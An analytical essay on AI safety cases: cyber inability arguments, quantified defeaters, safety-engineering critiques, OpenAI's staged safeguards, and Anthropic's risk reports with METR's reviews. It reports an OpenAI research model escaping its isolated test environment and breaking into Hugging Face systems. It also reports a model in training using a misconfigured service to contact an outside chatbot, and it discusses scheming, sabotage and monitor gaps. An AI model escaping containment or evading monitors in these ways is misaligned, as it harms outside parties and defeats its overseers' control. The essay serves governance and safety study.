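Inability is the easiest of the four arguments to test, but it weakens as models improve. In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought it might be adequate for the models of the time. That view is much harder to defend for cyberattacks now that Claude has found hundreds of bugs in open-source libraries and, in July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke into another company's systems. The cyber inability case is still worth following in detail because other researchers have since expanded it and tried to quantify it.

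### From a test score to the top claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) presents a template whose top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support this one, that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out known kinds of attack, even with its safeguards removed, and that it poses no risk of new kinds.

To support the claim about known attacks, developers first describe how particular attackers could do damage with the model's help. They then design exercises, called proxy tasks, that stand in for the attackers' work, and decide how to run the model on them. Read upwards from the evidence, one branch goes roughly like this:

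1. The model attempts a set of exercises in finding software vulnerabilities and scores no higher than an apprentice would. A second reviewer checks the result.
2. Attackers couldn't get much more out of the model than the testers did, so it lacks the skill the exercises measure.
3. The exercises are a fair stand-in for the attackers' work, so the model wouldn't help with that work.
4. The developers have considered every important way of using the model in known kinds of attack, so it wouldn't help with any of them.

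Barrett and colleagues treat the claim about the score as certain once the evidence is available, because it only describes what happened in the test. Steps 2 to 4 are uncertain because people have to judge how far the result applies beyond the test. Goemans and colleagues list defeaters for these steps: attackers may train the model further on their own data, one dangerous skill may not show up in an overall score, and evaluators under pressure may choose tasks that suit the developer. A proof checker could confirm that the top claim follows from the claims below it, but not that an exercise resembles a real attack.

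Nobody can design exercises for attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues propose watching for new attacks after deployment. Feakins and colleagues criticised the claim about such attacks for resting directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues had already sketched such an argument to see how much confidence it could support.

### Putting numbers on the argument

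In their sketch, the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. A side-claim is that each step follows the last without delay. The evidence for the shutdown is a successful rehearsal, and the defeater is that staff might not follow the procedure under real pressure. A related argument is that an attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in those seven days, because no new kind of attack has done more in the week after its detection. This argument extrapolates from attacks mostly carried out without AI, so it deserves little weight.

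Barrett and colleagues estimated how likely the template's defeaters were to hold by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of each other's answers and forecast again. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist and futurist. The rounds ended once the answers were close enough, or after the fifth round.

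| Defeater | Panel's estimate that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermines the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Overall scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
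| The model schemes and gets round the fine-tuning | 19% |

Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove or reduce most of these defeaters. They value the method because it is reproducible. Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. But 50 copies of one model share its errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people.

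Barrett and colleagues also tested the panel on 100 questions with known answers and found it better calibrated than forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that things it called 70% likely came closer to happening 70% of the time. This is limited reassurance because the panel tended to give middling probabilities, and a forecaster who gives every question the same average probability can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. The test questions also had definite answers, whereas it isn't clear what would settle whether "overall scores miss real capabilities".

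For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed their own confidence figures for the seven-day argument, since the panel hadn't supplied any. They assumed that the evidence gave 60% confidence in detection, 90% in the revision and 80% in the shutdown. Multiplying the three figures gives 43% confidence overall, which fell to about 20% once they included the four side-claims. When they instead added up the doubts and subtracted the sum from 100%, the result was negative, and they rounded it to zero.

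They then calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. A case with 50 components would require 99.9% confidence in each, if the components were independent and all had to hold.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for claims like these. The shutdown claim, for example, requires forecasting whether executives would switch off a product that earns money. The simple formulas also leave out the dependence between the three components, which may share a budget and staff. The hardest problem is unforeseen attacks. If reviewers doubt that monitoring would catch them in time, Assurance 2.0 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk, but nobody can estimate the damage from an attack they can't describe.

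A developer could make a weaker claim and argue that the chance of cyber damage above some figure is below some percentage, rather than that the system poses no cyber risk. The company's claim about its filter already has this form. Barrett and colleagues also think that trying to produce the numbers improves a safety case even if nobody believes the total, because it forces people to look for gaps. They recommend that the team look for flaws in the argument first, then colleagues outside the team, and finally outsiders. As a precedent, they cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could have launched by accident.

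### The safety engineers' critique

Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases start too late. Developers usually test a finished model and argue that it is safe because nothing bad happened. In aviation, Feakins and colleagues write, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. In an AI safety case that covered development, developers might explain what they removed from the training data to keep the model from learning about weapons, or why they chose a design whose reasoning people can read.

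They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a document for approving a decision somebody has already made. They reject the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weak systems, arguing that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety may depend on the people running it.

Older safety methods are usually said to assume a stable design. An aircraft engineer can say what each part is for and how it should behave, but nobody designs a language model's abilities one by one, and each new generation can do things its developers didn't plan. OpenAI cites this "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as the reason it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

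This is a good reason to expect weaker evidence from AI developers, but not to wait until after training to start collecting it. An incident in July 2026 supports the engineers' view. During an internal test of its hacking skills, the OpenAI research model escaped its isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so no one would have written a safety case for its release. Even the risk assessments in OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework apply to models the company has deployed externally, and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

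### What OpenAI relies on

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers models from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes it in detail. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the most important safeguards change from stage to stage.

| Stage | What carries most of the weight | How OpenAI tests it |
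|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Teams of its strongest models try to break out |
| Use by staff | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring | Tests for specific failures, and replays of past coding work |
| Public release | The model's own behaviour, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | More evaluations, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers |

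Of the four arguments, OpenAI relies on control during research, because it says it can't yet count on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm. As the model reaches more people, OpenAI also relies increasingly on trustworthiness. 日本時事新聞 describes no formal proofs at any stage. OpenAI uses testing to support each move to the next stage and relies heavily on monitoring between moves. An internal safety group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

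In September, a model in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but that figure excludes the time people take to decide, which seems to have caused most of the delay in September. However, a run now stops automatically if internet access is detected.

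The seven-day argument lacked this kind of evidence. A real shutdown took hours, and managers accepted an 11-day pause despite the cost. It is only one incident, though, and stopping a research run is easier than switching off a product with paying customers.

A monitor that raises no alerts is also a fallible checker, because it reports only the problems it can detect. In July, OpenAI began treating the breach as a security incident a day after an internal service that the model was misusing became unstable and stopped. To estimate how often its monitors miss misbehaviour, the company would have to plant some and measure how much they catch.

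OpenAI records doubts by writing the dissenting reports that its training guidelines require and by publishing some incidents. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree about publishing it, the internal safety group decides. This makes it harder to hide a failure, but the company still makes the final decision.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for a level of risk, expressed in words such as "very low". According to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 edition describes what the models can do, how they behave and which safeguards apply for each kind of threat, then rates the overall risk. The evidence comes from tests and observation, but experts judge which phrase fits it, so two reviewers could agree on every test result and choose different phrases.

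Outside review is therefore especially useful. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR had access to material that Anthropic hadn't published. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. This conclusion is from an updated version of the review, which METR wrote knowing what revisions Anthropic planned.

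METR's finding is an undercutting defeater. It shows that the report gave readers too little reason to believe the risk was very low, but it doesn't show that the risk was high. The review appeared in May, at least two months after Opus 4.6 was released, so it couldn't have influenced the release decision.

METR more favourably reviewed a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and added an appendix explaining how its two reviews differ, so readers can see how the assessment changed after criticism, which is possible for few safety cases.

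The public can't see everything METR saw, however, so for the unpublished evidence it has to trust METR's assessment of Anthropic's judgement. The arrangement is also voluntary. According to thezvi, the trust that can request an outside review of Anthropic's reports hadn't done so for the August edition. METR did review that report later, and said in November that the report understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

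### Should catastrophic claims rest only on sound evidence?

Some people would, with good reason, admit only sound evidence when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Attackers, or the model itself, may exploit whatever a fallible check misses, and a developer who can learn from many small failures may not be able to learn from a very large one. Ord and colleagues' point about tiny risks also supports this view, since evidence with an unknown error rate leaves too much room for a flawed argument. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this position when they ask for at least a measure of how much a search has left uncovered.

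Followed strictly, the rule would reject every case described above. Some of its supporters would accept that and say a developer who can't produce sound evidence shouldn't build the system. That position is coherent, but it changes the question from what counts as evidence to whether any developer would stop building.

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, suggests that a high-assurance case might have to show that a company has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime. If the company released 20 dangerous models, each would have to have, on average, less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing one. Greenblatt expects that companies won't be able to make such a case if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, and that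 most wouldn't voluntarily slow down because they lacked one.

Barrett and colleagues' arithmetic suggests he is right about the difficulty. If the failure of the seven-day claim meant catastrophe, each of its seven components would need 99.96% confidence to keep the total risk within 0.25%. Most failures would do far less damage, so the real requirement is lower, but nobody knows by how much. The record is mixed on whether companies would stop. OpenAI's September pause shows that a company will sometimes halt training after a containment failure, but it doesn't show that one would refuse to release a model because its safety case is too weak.

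### Should everything count for something?

Others would admit any evidence and weigh it. A reviewer who ignores a red-team exercise that found no problems, because the method is unsound, must still make a decision, but with less information. A rule that excludes unsound evidence can also exclude the better of two results, as it would with randomised smoothing.

Weighing also shows when a second piece of evidence adds something. Barrett and colleagues use this formula, where C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two pieces of evidence:

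P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence helps most if it would be likely when the claim is true but unlikely when it is false. Suppose a developer watches for new attacks by scanning criminals' chat groups, and a test of the scanning leaves a reviewer 80% confident that the developer would catch new attacks. The developer also gets reports from other companies' security teams, and a test of those reports goes well. If a good result has a 90% chance when the claim is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the reviewer's confidence rises to 92%. If both sources draw on the same information, the second result may be 90% likely either way, and confidence stays at 80%.

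The developer usually chooses the numbers and the threshold, which is a problem because it wants to deploy. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. An executive may see only the words "low risk" and not know that they rest on a weak estimate at the bottom of the tree.

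Feakins and colleagues report a related complaint from Greenblatt, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks, beginning at the start of development. This answers his complaint if developers use the method as safety engineers intend, but it is a weaker answer if a company has already chosen its launch date.

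### Support, but never the only support

A third position allows heuristic results in a safety case only if no claim depends on them alone. Its best argument is that testers can check an alarming estimate but often cannot check a reassuring one, so the claim should rest mainly on other evidence.

This seems the most workable of the three positions, but it needs to apply to each claim separately. In the seven-day argument, all three steps have to succeed. Suppose rehearsals support the revision and the shutdown, but only the panel of language models supports detection. Most of the evidence would then come from rehearsals, but the conclusion would depend entirely on the panel, because nothing else would reveal a failure to detect an attack. A reviewer can find such weak points by removing all the heuristic evidence and checking which claims no longer have any support.

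The company's claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 would pass this test for requests like those in the filter's trial, because the trial supports it without any heuristic estimate. A claim that the filter will never release one particular recipe, however users ask for it, would fail. If the company has only a heuristic estimate to support that claim, it should record the claim as an open doubt, and someone with the authority to delay the launch should decide whether to accept the risk.
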